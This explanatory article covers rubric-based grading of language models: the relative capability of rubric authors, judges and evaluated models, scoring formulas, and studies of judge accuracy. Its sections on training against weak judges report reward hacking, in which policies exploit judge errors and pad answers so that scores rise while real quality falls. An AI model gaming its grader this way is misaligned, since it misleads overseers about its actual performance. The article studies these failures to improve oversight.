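# Relative capability of rubric author, judge and evaluated model

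## The three roles and their possible orderings

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer. Developers of large language models use rubrics to grade work that no simple program can check, such as medical advice, legal analysis and research reports. Language models often write the rubrics as well as apply them, so a grading setup may contain three models. The author writes the rubric, the judge applies it, and the evaluated model produces the answers being graded.

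The rubric author, judge and evaluated model can differ widely in ability. A strong author may help a weak judge catch mistakes it would otherwise miss, but a weak author may leave out of the rubric exactly the mistakes that a strong model makes. The mistakes that grading can detect therefore depend on which of the three are more capable than the others, and at which tasks.

### From criteria to a grade

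*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) gives an example from medicine. A man who weighs 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood), and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies his base deficit, here 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre, by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 mEq. Correcting the whole deficit quickly has its own risks, so the reference answer, a trusted answer that the rubric author sees while writing the rubric, recommends only about 150 mEq.

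The author turns this into criteria that a judge can answer with yes or no, and gives each one a weight. The full rubric has seven criteria, of which four are enough here. Suppose that the evaluated model applies the formula correctly, uses the right patient data and then recommends the whole 780 mEq. The judge takes the criteria one at a time:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's answer |
|---|---|---|
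| Applies the formula (base deficit × weight × 0.3) | 5 | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | no |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | 4 | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | yes |

It remains to combine the judge's answers into a grade. Gunjal and colleagues use a weighted sum. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$, and let $c_j(x,y)$ be 1 if the judge answers yes and 0 if the judge answers no. With $k$ criteria the grade is

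$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

In the example, this comes to 8/17, or about 0.47. If all the weights are equal, the grade is the share of criteria that the answer satisfies.

A stricter rule passes an answer only if it satisfies every criterion. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), a paper on training models to follow instructions, gives this all-must-pass rule as a product:

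$$r(x,y) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} c_j(x,y)$$

A single zero makes the product zero, so the answer with the excessive dose gets zero instead of nearly half marks. According to the same paper, this strictness is a drawback in training, because a weak model may never satisfy every criterion and then has nothing to learn from. Grading by the share of criteria satisfied avoids that problem but can give the same grade to two answers that fail in entirely different ways.

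Some rubrics also list errors. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) gives errors negative weights, so a raw score $s$ can fall below zero. It can rescale the score to between 0 and 1 by computing $(s-N)/A$, where $N$ is the sum of the negative weights and $A$ is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. Gunjal and colleagues also try a looser method, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. The judge then also decides how to combine the criteria, and has some freedom to consider things that no criterion mentions.

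The rubric author usually works without seeing the answers. *EvoLM* (2026) treats the rubric writer and the judge as separate components. It defines the rubric as a function of the question alone, $r = \rho(q)$, and the score as a function of the question, rubric and answer, $s = J(q, r, a)$. The author therefore has to guess how answers will go wrong. If nobody had thought of the full-dose mistake in the bicarbonate case, the rubric might have contained the formula and the patient data but nothing about the dose.

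The grades are used either to measure a model or to train it through reinforcement learning. *AdvancedIF* (2025), by He, Li and colleagues, is a benchmark that measures models on more than 1,600 prompts. Human experts wrote its criteria, OpenAI's o3-mini judges the answers, and a model's result is the percentage of its answers that satisfy every criterion. In training, the model produces several answers to a question, the judge grades them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the higher-graded ones more likely. Papers on training often call the evaluated model the policy and the judge the verifier. Faults in the grading matter more in training, because the model can learn to exploit a gap in the rubric that would only distort a measurement. Training also makes the evaluated model more capable, so an author who was clearly more capable than the model at the start may not be by the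 end.

### Solving, specifying and checking

The three roles call on different skills, so a single ranking of the models by general ability or size is not enough. Solving the bicarbonate question requires knowing the formula and having the sense not to follow it to the letter. Specifying a good answer requires knowing what all acceptable answers have in common and having some idea of where other models will make mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that this is why criteria about likely errors are hard to generate. Checking whether an answer recommends about 150 mEq requires little more than the ability to read.

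How much the judge needs to know depends on how the rubric author phrased the criterion. One rubric that Chen and colleagues print, for an essay on the Taj Mahal and radiocarbon dating, deducts points for factual errors about the half-life and decay of carbon-14. It does not give the half-life, so the judge needs some of the knowledge that the evaluated model needed. Gunjal and colleagues recommend criteria that a judge can assess without specialist knowledge, which in effect means that the rubric author should do the difficult thinking beforehand. The rubric author can do this when the criterion concerns a dose, but it is much less clear that they can when it concerns the soundness of a long argument.

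Solving problems and judging solutions are overlapping skills. *S2J* (2025), a paper on models that grade answers, argues that a model's ability to solve problems limits its ability to judge solutions, though it also notes that models often misjudge answers to problems they can solve. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes cases where a model reaches the right result but misidentifies the first error in another solution, and cases where it fails the problem but still recognises a correct solution.

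Skill at specifying is also distinct from skill at solving. Chen and colleagues trained fairly small models only to write rubrics. Rubrics from the larger of these models rank answers more like experts' rubrics do than GPT-5.2's rubrics do, although GPT-5.2 is a far stronger model in general. Researchers who want to measure how good a judge is at checking therefore have to keep rubric quality from affecting the result. *Rubricon* (2026) does so by giving its judges criteria written by human experts and comparing the judges' decisions with those of expert graders.

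Differences in information can look like differences in capability. In AdvancedIF, the person who wrote each prompt also wrote its criteria, so they know what the prompt was meant to achieve even if the evaluated model would write the better reply. Similarly, a model that is given a reference answer when it writes a rubric can copy a dose that it could not have worked out. An author may therefore be ahead of the evaluated model on one question because of a note in its prompt, and behind it on the next.

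### Six orderings

For a given task, one can still rank the three models by capability and treat the differences between their roles as corrections. The three comparisons are author with evaluated model, judge with evaluated model, and author with judge. Each can go two ways, which gives eight combinations. Two of these are circular (the author outranks the evaluated model, which outranks the judge, which outranks the author, or the same in reverse) and are impossible on a single scale, which leaves six strict orderings.

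Most of the possible orderings already occur in published work. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge with 1.7 billion parameters to train a policy with 4 billion, on rubrics written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Chen and colleagues cover three orderings in one setup, because their 27-billion-parameter judge reads answers from models as small as Qwen3-4B and as strong as GPT-5.2, while the models that write the rubrics have between 4 and 14 billion parameters.

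The remaining ordering goes a small step beyond what researchers have done. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) describes a tool in which a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads examination papers once and extracts a rubric for each question. Cheaper models such as GPT-5.6 Luna then do all the repeated grading. If a later, stronger model took the same examinations, it would outrank both the rubric author and the judge.

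| Strongest | Middle | Weakest | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Judge | Evaluated model | Gunjal and colleagues: GPT-4o writes, GPT-4o-mini judges, Qwen2.5-7B answers |
| Author | Evaluated model | Judge | Xie and colleagues: o3-mini writes, Qwen3-4B answers, Qwen3-1.7B judges |
| Judge | Author | Evaluated model | Chen and colleagues: the 27B model judges, a 14B model writes, Qwen3-4B answers |
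| Judge | Evaluated model | Author | Chen and colleagues: the 27B model judges, Qwen3-14B answers, a 4B model writes |
| Evaluated model | Judge | Author | Chen and colleagues: GPT-5.2 answers, the 27B model judges, an 8B model writes |
| Evaluated model | Author | Judge | Plausible extension of Lin: a later model answers, GPT-5.6 Sol writes, GPT-5.6 Luna judges |

These placements are based on model size and general standing, which is a crude measure. Ranked by skill at writing rubrics, the small rubric-writing models in Chen and colleagues' setup would move up. Strict orderings also leave out ties, which are common because one model can fill several roles. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a single model answers the questions, writes the rubrics and grades the answers.

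The comparison between author and evaluated model is the most useful of the three for sorting these cases. When the judge answers fixed criteria and a fixed rule combines the results, a flaw that bears on no criterion cannot lower the grade, however good the judge is. A judge with a doctor's knowledge would have to give full marks to the 780 mEq answer if the rubric covered only the formula and the patient data. A weak judge can still use a strong author's knowledge wherever the criteria are concrete enough. The judge's strength matters in every case, but only in applying the criteria the author has written.

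Cost also favors making the author stronger than the judge. The author writes a rubric once per question, while the judge grades every answer, so developers can usually afford a strong author even when they want a cheap judge. The exception is when the evaluated model is the strongest available, because no stronger author exists. This case is part of a wider problem in AI safety, which is how to supervise models whose work the supervisor, whether a person or a weaker model, cannot reliably check unaided. Methods for doing this are called scalable oversight, and they aim to keep supervision useful as models become more capable.

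Rubrics are one of several candidate methods. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), for instance, a weak model comments on a stronger model's answers without having to supply the right answer or a final verdict. A weak rubric author's task is similar but harder, because it must usually write the rubric before the answers exist.

### What the rubric has to add

If a weak judge grades well using a strong author's rubric, the judge might have graded just as well without it, or the author might have graded better by reading the answers itself. To determine what the rubric adds in any of the six orderings, we therefore need to compare the judge's grades using the rubric with the grades each model would give on its own, the judge without the rubric and the author by grading directly.

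Testing the judge alone uses the same setup without the rubric. The judge sees the question and the answer and gives either an overall verdict, which *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) calls a free-form verdict, or a score from 1 to 10, as in one of Gunjal and colleagues' baselines. *RubricBench* (2026) adds an intermediate condition in which the judge writes its own rubric and then applies it. Any improvement over the plain verdict must come from listing criteria first, since no other model has contributed knowledge. The benchmark then replaces the judge's rubric with one written by people, which shows how well the judge can work from good criteria.

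When the author grades directly, it reads every answer and judges it using all its knowledge and any objections it forms only on reading. This is the more expensive baseline. For $n$ answers to a question with $k$ criteria, direct grading takes $n$ readings by the author. With a rubric, the author writes once and the judge, if it handles criteria separately, makes $n \times k$ small decisions. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 answers to each question during training, so a rubric saves considerable author time. Direct grading is also the easier baseline to forget. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, lists a judge without a rubric among the baselines that studies of generated rubrics need, but does not list the rubric's author as a grader.

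A good result is hard to interpret without the second baseline, in which the author grades alone. If grading with the rubric improves on the judge alone but not on the author, the rubric has transferred the author's judgement to a cheaper grader. That may be well worth having, but anyone who relies on the grades is then relying on the author. If it improves on both, the two models together have caught something that neither would have caught alone, which is the more interesting claim for oversight. A rubric can also make grading worse, for instance when a weak author's list keeps the judge from noticing problems it would have noticed without the list.

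All of this assumes a sensible measure of good grading. Accuracy alone is inadequate because a grader that fails every answer is 90 percent accurate on a test set where 90 percent of the answers are flawed. Asgari and colleagues therefore report both the share of correct answers that pass and the share of flawed answers that fail. A rubric that raises the second share at the expense of the first has made the grading stricter, which a developer could do without a rubric by raising the pass mark.

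## Which errors come from the author and which from the judge

A wrong grade can come from the rubric or from the judge. If the rubric leaves out a requirement, includes an unnecessary one or states something false, its author has made a specification error, and the rubric needs to be fixed. If the rubric is sound but the judge gives the wrong answer to one of its criteria, the judge has made an application error, which usually calls for a better judge.

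*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a specification error in a spreadsheet task. A user asks for a Total column on one sheet of a workbook and wants the other sheets left alone. The rubric has three criteria: the column exists, each total equals the sum of its row, and no other sheet has changed. One model writes a formula in each row. Another pastes in the same numbers as constants, so the totals will be wrong as soon as somebody edits the data. Both answers get the same grade because no criterion covers whether the totals update.

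Now suppose a model writes the formulas correctly but also restyles a header on another sheet. The criterion does not specify whether restyling counts as a change, so one judge may pass the answer and another may fail it. This inconsistency appears in the judges' verdicts but comes from the author's wording, so author errors and judge errors are not always easy to tell apart.

### A simple model of missed flaws

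The following model is only an illustration, but it helps to keep the two roles apart. Suppose that an answer contains one flaw. Let $c$ be the probability that the rubric has a criterion that the flaw violates, and let $t$ be the probability that the judge, given such a criterion, correctly marks it as failed. Then

$$P(\text{caught}) \approx c \times t$$

If $c = 0.8$ and $t = 0.9$, grading catches 72 flaws out of 100. Of the 28 it misses, 20 have no criterion and the judge overlooks the other 8. A perfect judge would catch 80, so $c$ is the upper limit on the share of flaws any judge can catch with this rubric. Raising the smaller of the two numbers always helps more than raising the larger by the same amount. Here, five extra points of coverage catch 4.5 more flaws per hundred, while five extra points of judge accuracy catch 4.

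Let $d$ be the share of flaws that the judge catches without a rubric. Under this model, a rubric helps only if $c \times t > d$, or equivalently $c > d/t$. A judge that catches 60% of flaws on its own and applies criteria with $t = 0.9$ gains from any rubric that covers more than two thirds of the flaws. If the judge catches 75% on its own, the rubric has to cover more than 83%, so the rubric in the example, which covers 80%, would make the grading slightly worse. A judge that catches more flaws on its own therefore needs a better author. The same test can compare using the rubric with having the author grade directly, if $d$ is replaced by the share of flaws that the author would catch.

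This account is simplified in several ways. One flaw may violate two criteria, which gives the judge two chances to catch it. A criterion may also carry so little weight that failing it hardly changes the grade. Most importantly, $c$ depends on the answers as well as the rubric. A rubric that covers nearly every mistake a weak model makes may cover few of a stronger model's mistakes, and training can shift a model toward mistakes that the rubric does not cover.

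Hasanbeig and colleagues tested how much the rubric matters by changing it while keeping the judge fixed. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the same workbooks from a spreadsheet benchmark twice, with the same tools and instructions but different rubrics. It had written one rubric itself, from the task and the source workbook. The other came from the RubricCraft pipeline, which tries a draft rubric out on attempted solutions and repairs criteria that overlook errors or penalize valid alternatives. Of 312 wrong workbooks, the judge passed 42.6% with its own rubric and 29.5% with the RubricCraft one. Of the 190 workbooks that the benchmark's own checker accepts, the judge failed 2.6% with its own rubric and none with the RubricCraft one, so the RubricCraft rubric was not simply stricter.

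Comparing the RubricCraft rubric with the plain one clearly shows that the rubric can change the result, but it does not test author capability. The RubricCraft pipeline receives the differences between the reference solution and the source workbook, while the plain rubric's author does not, so some of the improvement may come from better information.

Reference solutions can also introduce specification errors. Hasanbeig and colleagues repaired some rubrics using attempts from three families of models, then had other models audit 19 of the repairs. The reference solution was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks. The auditing models rated 11 repairs as improvements and 4 as regressions. In one kind of regression, the repaired rubric accepted a mistake that all three families had made. Comparing a rubric with real attempts can thus reveal what the author forgot, but it offers little protection against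 errors that the author and the solvers share.

### When correct answers fail

Grading should also let correct answers through, and here a long rubric can be a liability. Suppose that a rubric has ten sound criteria and that the judge wrongly fails a correct answer on each of them 5% of the time. If an answer has to satisfy every criterion and the errors are independent, the share of correct answers that pass is

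$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If a correct answer must pass all ten criteria in a rubric, a judge that is right 95% of the time on each criterion still fails four correct answers in ten. With three criteria, 86% of correct answers would pass, and with twenty, 36% would. A weighted sum reduces the effect of these errors, because each wrong verdict removes only that criterion's weight and the average correct answer loses 5% of its grade. Under the all-must-pass rule, each criterion that an author adds to raise $c$ also gives the judge another chance to fail a good answer.

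In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to grade answers to questions about images, with about three criteria per question. The trained model scored 95.0% of individual criteria correctly but only 87.3% of whole answers, close to the 85% or so expected if its errors were independent. Before training, the same model got 71.7% of criteria and 51.9% of whole answers right, far more whole answers than the 35% or so expected from independent errors. The untrained judge's errors probably clustered in certain answers.

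*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes judges whose verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria they consider at the same time, even though the answer stays the same. Multiplying the accuracies of single criteria therefore gives only a rough estimate.

Rubric authors also cause false failures. Hasanbeig and colleagues call a criterion unfair if it demands something the task does not require, such as one particular method when several would work. Improving the judge can make grades worse under such a criterion, because a careful judge will fail good answers that a careless one might have let through.

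### How well judges apply a criterion

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how large $t$ is in practice. It contains 3,486 cases, each with an instruction, a model's answer, one criterion and a label for whether the answer meets it. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that are met and on criteria that are not, so guessing scores 50%. In the easy cases, four strong judges agreed on the label once they looked at the criterion separately. In the hard cases they still disagreed, and two further models settled the label by reading the four judges' reasons.

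GPT-4o, a common choice of judge in benchmarks of this kind, scored 84.4% on the easy cases and 56.0% on the hard ones, which is not much better than guessing. OpenAI's o3 scored 84.8% on the hard cases. Its score is probably inflated because it was one of the two models that settled the labels, but Gemini 3 Pro, which was not, scored 83.0%. All of these figures understate how well judges do on ordinary rubrics, because Pan and colleagues had discarded the criteria on which the four judges initially agreed. The figures still show that two judges can score similarly on clear criteria and differ greatly on disputed ones.

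*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used human labels throughout and tested judges on much longer material. The best judges reached 94.7% balanced accuracy on research reports and 89.4% on the records of coding agents. Human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges were about as reliable as people. The gap between strong and weak judges depended on the task, so a small judge may be good enough for one kind of work and not for another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scored 88.1% on the research reports, only a few points behind the leaders, but 71.6% on the coding records, which are about seven times as long and spread the evidence over many steps.

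Peng and colleagues also found that judges sometimes accepted partial evidence as if it satisfied the whole criterion, and sometimes added requirements that the criterion did not contain. The three strongest judges made largely different mistakes, sharing only 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding. Asking one judge to vote several times helped only up to three to five votes, because extra votes cannot remove a mistake that the judge makes every time. The small overlap between judges' errors suggests that the money would be better spent on a second judge from a different developer than on more votes from the same one.

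The grading procedure also affects $t$. Developers who save money by grading a whole rubric at once are in effect using a weaker judge. In Pan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 was 82.2% accurate when it reasoned about one criterion at a time and 70.4% when it reasoned about the whole list at once. Peng and colleagues found that putting four or five criteria into one call lowered every judge's accuracy on coding, often by more than ten points.

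The author's wording matters too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a simple predictor that uses only a criterion's text, not the answer, and predicts the judge's verdict better than chance. This is partly expected, because demanding criteria fail more often even when the judge makes no mistakes. The paper also attributes some of the judge's difficulty to vague and inconsistent wording, though it does not claim to have shown cause and effect. If wording does have this effect, a good author can raise $t$ as well as $c$ by writing criteria that are easy to apply.

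A judge may also make little use of the rubric. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) had 48 experts grade university-level mathematical proofs written by five models, then had seven judge models grade the same proofs under two rubrics. The expert rubric allows steps that a specialist would find obvious, while the course rubric penalizes using advanced theorems without deriving them. The grades of GPT-5.2 Pro, overall the judge closest to the experts, correlated with the experts' grades at 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course rubric. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the judge's own standard for a correct proof largely overrides the instructions.

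The comparison is indirect because the human experts graded only under the expert rubric. Average scores fell only slightly under the course rubric, for instance from 0.957 to 0.926 for proofs by Gemini 3.0 Pro, while human graders often took off half the marks or more when a proof relied on such a shortcut. A judge that behaves like this catches roughly the share $d$ that it would catch without a rubric, whoever wrote the rubric. Here, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the proofs that the experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%.

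The judges in this study gave each proof one overall score, so they could fall back on their own standards. Separate yes-or-no verdicts would probably tie a judge more closely to the rubric, but it could still make mistakes. RubricBench, for example, finds a limit on judges' accuracy even when people write the rubrics.

### Training against a weak judge

In a benchmark, a judge's random errors tend to average out. Training can be similarly forgiving. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty checkers in training, writes $\rho^+$ for the share of incorrect answers that the checker passes and $\rho^-$ for the share of correct answers that it fails. If the errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, they multiply the training signal by

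$$1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With error rates of 10% and 5%, 85% of the signal remains. The model learns more slowly, but it still learns the right thing.

Judges' errors usually follow patterns, which a model in training can learn to exploit. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises the score it is trained on while doing worse at the real task. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares training against over-generous checkers with training against an exact one, in a setting where the true reward of every answer is known. One over-generous checker lowered the true reward in every repeat of the experiment, significantly in most, and another did more damage. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately builds known biases into rubric judges to study how they trigger reward hacking.

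Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far a model exploits a rubric judge that nobody has tampered with. They trained the evaluated model, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical questions and, separately, on science questions, using existing rubrics and either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which took no part in the training, then regraded the answers with the same rubrics. Any gap between the panel's grades and the training judge's grades therefore comes from how the judges applied the criteria.

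Mahmoud and colleagues look at the criteria that the policy has just learned to satisfy, according to the training judge. They compare checkpoints, saved versions of the policy, that are 25 training steps apart. For question $i$ and criterion $k$, let $n_{ik}$ be 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint. Let $u_{ik}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it, and let $w_{ik}$ be its weight. The exploitation rate is

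$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, n_{ik}\, u_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, n_{ik}}$$

If the policy gains credit for three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 5, the exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. The measure is conservative because a criterion counts as exploited only if every panel member rejects it.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Undeserved credit, share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate during training |
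|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | rises from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | stays at 15–21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | stays at 19–28% |

In medicine, by the end of training with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly earned credit was for criteria that the whole panel rejected. This would be hard to predict from the weak judge's ordinary error rate, since only about 10% of its verdicts on the untrained policy's answers gave undeserved credit. But that policy met only about a quarter of the rubric by weight, so undeserved credit was already a large share of all credit, and training increased that share.

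The weak judge's scores kept rising, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress. But on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics by physicians, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge, using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher grades from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Within this range, making the evaluated model more capable neither increased the exploitation rate nor prevented exploitation.

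The 53,447 undeserved credits fall into three types of similar size. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. For instance, if a single criterion in the bicarbonate rubric asked for both a dose of 150 mEq and a reason for the partial correction, the judge might give credit for the dose alone. In 35%, the judge treated something as stated when the answer only implied it or left out the required explanation. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Rubric authors can reduce the largest group by splitting compound criteria into separate ones.

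Another remedy is to give the judge less to do. In Yu and colleagues' system, a model extracts a value such as a time or a number from the answer, and an ordinary program compares it with the correct value. Removing the program hardly changed accuracy on normal answers (95.0% with it, 95.3% without), but undeserved credit rose from 18.0% to 21.2% on answers designed to fool the judge and from 11.5% to 15.1% on answers that never stated a final result. Tests on normal answers alone would therefore not show the program's benefit.

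Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a stronger judge. They give the policy the rubric when it writes answers, then compare how probable those answers are under the same policy with and without the rubric. The smaller the difference, the more the policy has learned the rubric's requirements. In all four runs, this measure had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's grades, and it peaked within 100 steps of them. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training against a weak judge, but not to detect errors in the rubric, because it takes the rubric as the standard.

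All of these rates depend on a panel of models, which may share blind spots with the judges. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared graders with human experts on other answers, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, as high as the panel. Some of the 15–21% under the strong judge may therefore be reasonable disagreement rather than exploitation. The rise under the weak judge is harder to explain this way, particularly since HealthBench scores fell at the same time. Each setup had only one training run, so the exact figures could change in a repeat experiment.

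### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

The second finding of Mahmoud and colleagues concerns specification error. They compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with answers from the same model before training. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained base model on 78.4% when comparing the answers without them.

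On scales from 1 to 7, the rubric-free graders gave the trained model 1.07 points more for completeness but 0.85 less for factual correctness, 1.10 less for relevance and 2.91 less for conciseness. Its overall score was 1.02 points lower. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of incorrect claims had risen with their length.

The content of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% goes to criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. An author can list what a good answer should mention much more easily than all the ways an answer can be misleading or bloated. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%,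 while the share of error and unwanted-content criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. In the simple model, $t$ was high, but $c$ was low for the flaws that training encouraged.

A better judge reduced the trained medical model's loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95, according to GPT-5.4 grading alone. But better application of the same rubric cannot be expected to remove the remaining loss. A comparison with HealthBench also suggests that the balance of the rubric contributes to the loss. HealthBench rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to errors and unwanted content, and the trained model's overall score on HealthBench questions fell by only 0.24 points. The questions also differ, however, so the balance of the rubrics may not be the only cause.

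The second group of graders, though called rubric-free, in effect had a short general rubric. Their instructions listed five qualities to score, including conciseness, and specified that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This rubric penalized what the trained model had learned to do. That standard seems reasonable for medical advice, but another prompt might have produced a smaller reversal. Mahmoud and colleagues also note that their evidence for the role of presence criteria is correlational. They did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away.

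### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains the reversal differently, attributing much of it to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for a serious failure with easy points elsewhere. To test what a medical rubric rewards, the study edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and regraded them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the grade by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as grades moved when only the wording changed. Adding a needless high-risk test did not lower the grade. Anyone can run this kind of check before training by putting a known flaw into an answer and seeing whether the grade falls. The check measures coverage and judging together.

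The study's remedy, ProRubric, keeps what the criteria ask for but sorts them into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its weight only if all its criteria hold. If $W_g$ is the total weight of group $g$, and $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$, the grade is

$$R = \frac{\sum_g W_g \prod_{i \in g} q_i}{\sum_g W_g}$$

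Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer does something seriously wrong, such as delaying urgent care.

In the bicarbonate example, the answer that recommended 780 mEq earned 8 out of 17 points, for the formula and the patient data. Suppose the model learns to add a paragraph on why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, but still recommends the full dose. Under a weighted sum, its grade would rise to 12/17, even though the patient would get the same dose. If the dose and the explanation form one group, the grade stays at 8/17 until both are right.

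The study trained Qwen3-4B with both methods and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's own detailed criteria. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria, kept out of training, about whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient.

| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained with a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
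| Trained with the same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Trained with ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while training the model to write shorter answers recovered almost none. Each figure is an average over three training runs, so it is more reliable than a single-run result. In science, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered little, and the rewritten ProRubric groups did better.

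So the way criteria are combined matters, and a stronger judge would not have fixed the problem. But this does not refute the explanation that Mahmoud and colleagues give. Even with ProRubric, appropriateness is 17 points below where it started, and the answers are about three times as long as the untrained model's. ProRubric still adds the group scores together, so extra material can still earn points across groups. Both faults probably contribute, because a weighted sum rewards padding and a rubric without penalties never deducts points for it.

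Yu and colleagues also prevent this kind of compensation, using a stricter rule. Their rubrics mark some criteria as essential, and an answer gets zero if it clearly fails one of these or only partly satisfies two, however well it does on the rest.

Both remedies make the judge's task harder. If three criteria in a group each wrongly fail 5% of correct answers and the errors are independent, requiring an answer to pass all three would wrongly fail about 14% of correct answers. ProRubric has the judge give one verdict on the whole group, which avoids accumulating separate errors but turns the group into a compound criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges were most likely to give credit for a partial answer on compound criteria. Grouping therefore suits a strong judge better than a weak one, and the author still has to know which criteria belong together.

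## Authors stronger than the evaluated model

A rubric author that is more capable than the evaluated model can put facts the model lacks into the rubric, name mistakes the model is likely to make, and decide which of these facts and mistakes matter most.

A science question from the training data of Gunjal and colleagues illustrates all three. It asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and why. The one-sentence reference answer names ethanol but gives no reason. From this, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote seven criteria. An answer earns 5 points for naming ethanol and another 5 for explaining that ethanol is polar and benzene is not. It loses a point for assuming that Ksp, a constant for how ionic compounds dissolve, directly determines the solubility of boric acid, which is not ionic.

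Without the rubric, a judge would need to know some chemistry to tell a good explanation from a bad one. With it, the judge only has to check whether the answer contrasts a polar solvent with a non-polar one. Other criteria in the same rubric still require that knowledge. One is whether the answer analyses the "inherent chemical properties" of the acid and the solvents, but it names none of these properties. Another gives 4 points for explaining the effect of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" in the question, which o3-mini copied without comment.

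Gunjal and colleagues tested which parts of a rubric help by removing some and training the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rest. o3-mini wrote the rubrics with access to reference answers, and the scores come from 1,000 held-out questions in the medical benchmark HealthBench.

| Rubric used in training | Score after training |
|---|---|
| All criteria | 37.2% |
| Without criteria about likely mistakes | 37.2% |
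| Without labels of importance | 38.8% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

The additional facts seem to have helped, since the score drops by 2.3 points when only the essential criteria remain. The author's predictions of mistakes made no difference, and its priorities may have done slight harm. Predicting mistakes could still be useful, because o3-mini had to guess what Qwen2.5-7B would get wrong, and its guesses may have been poor.

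### Rubrics compared with direct scoring

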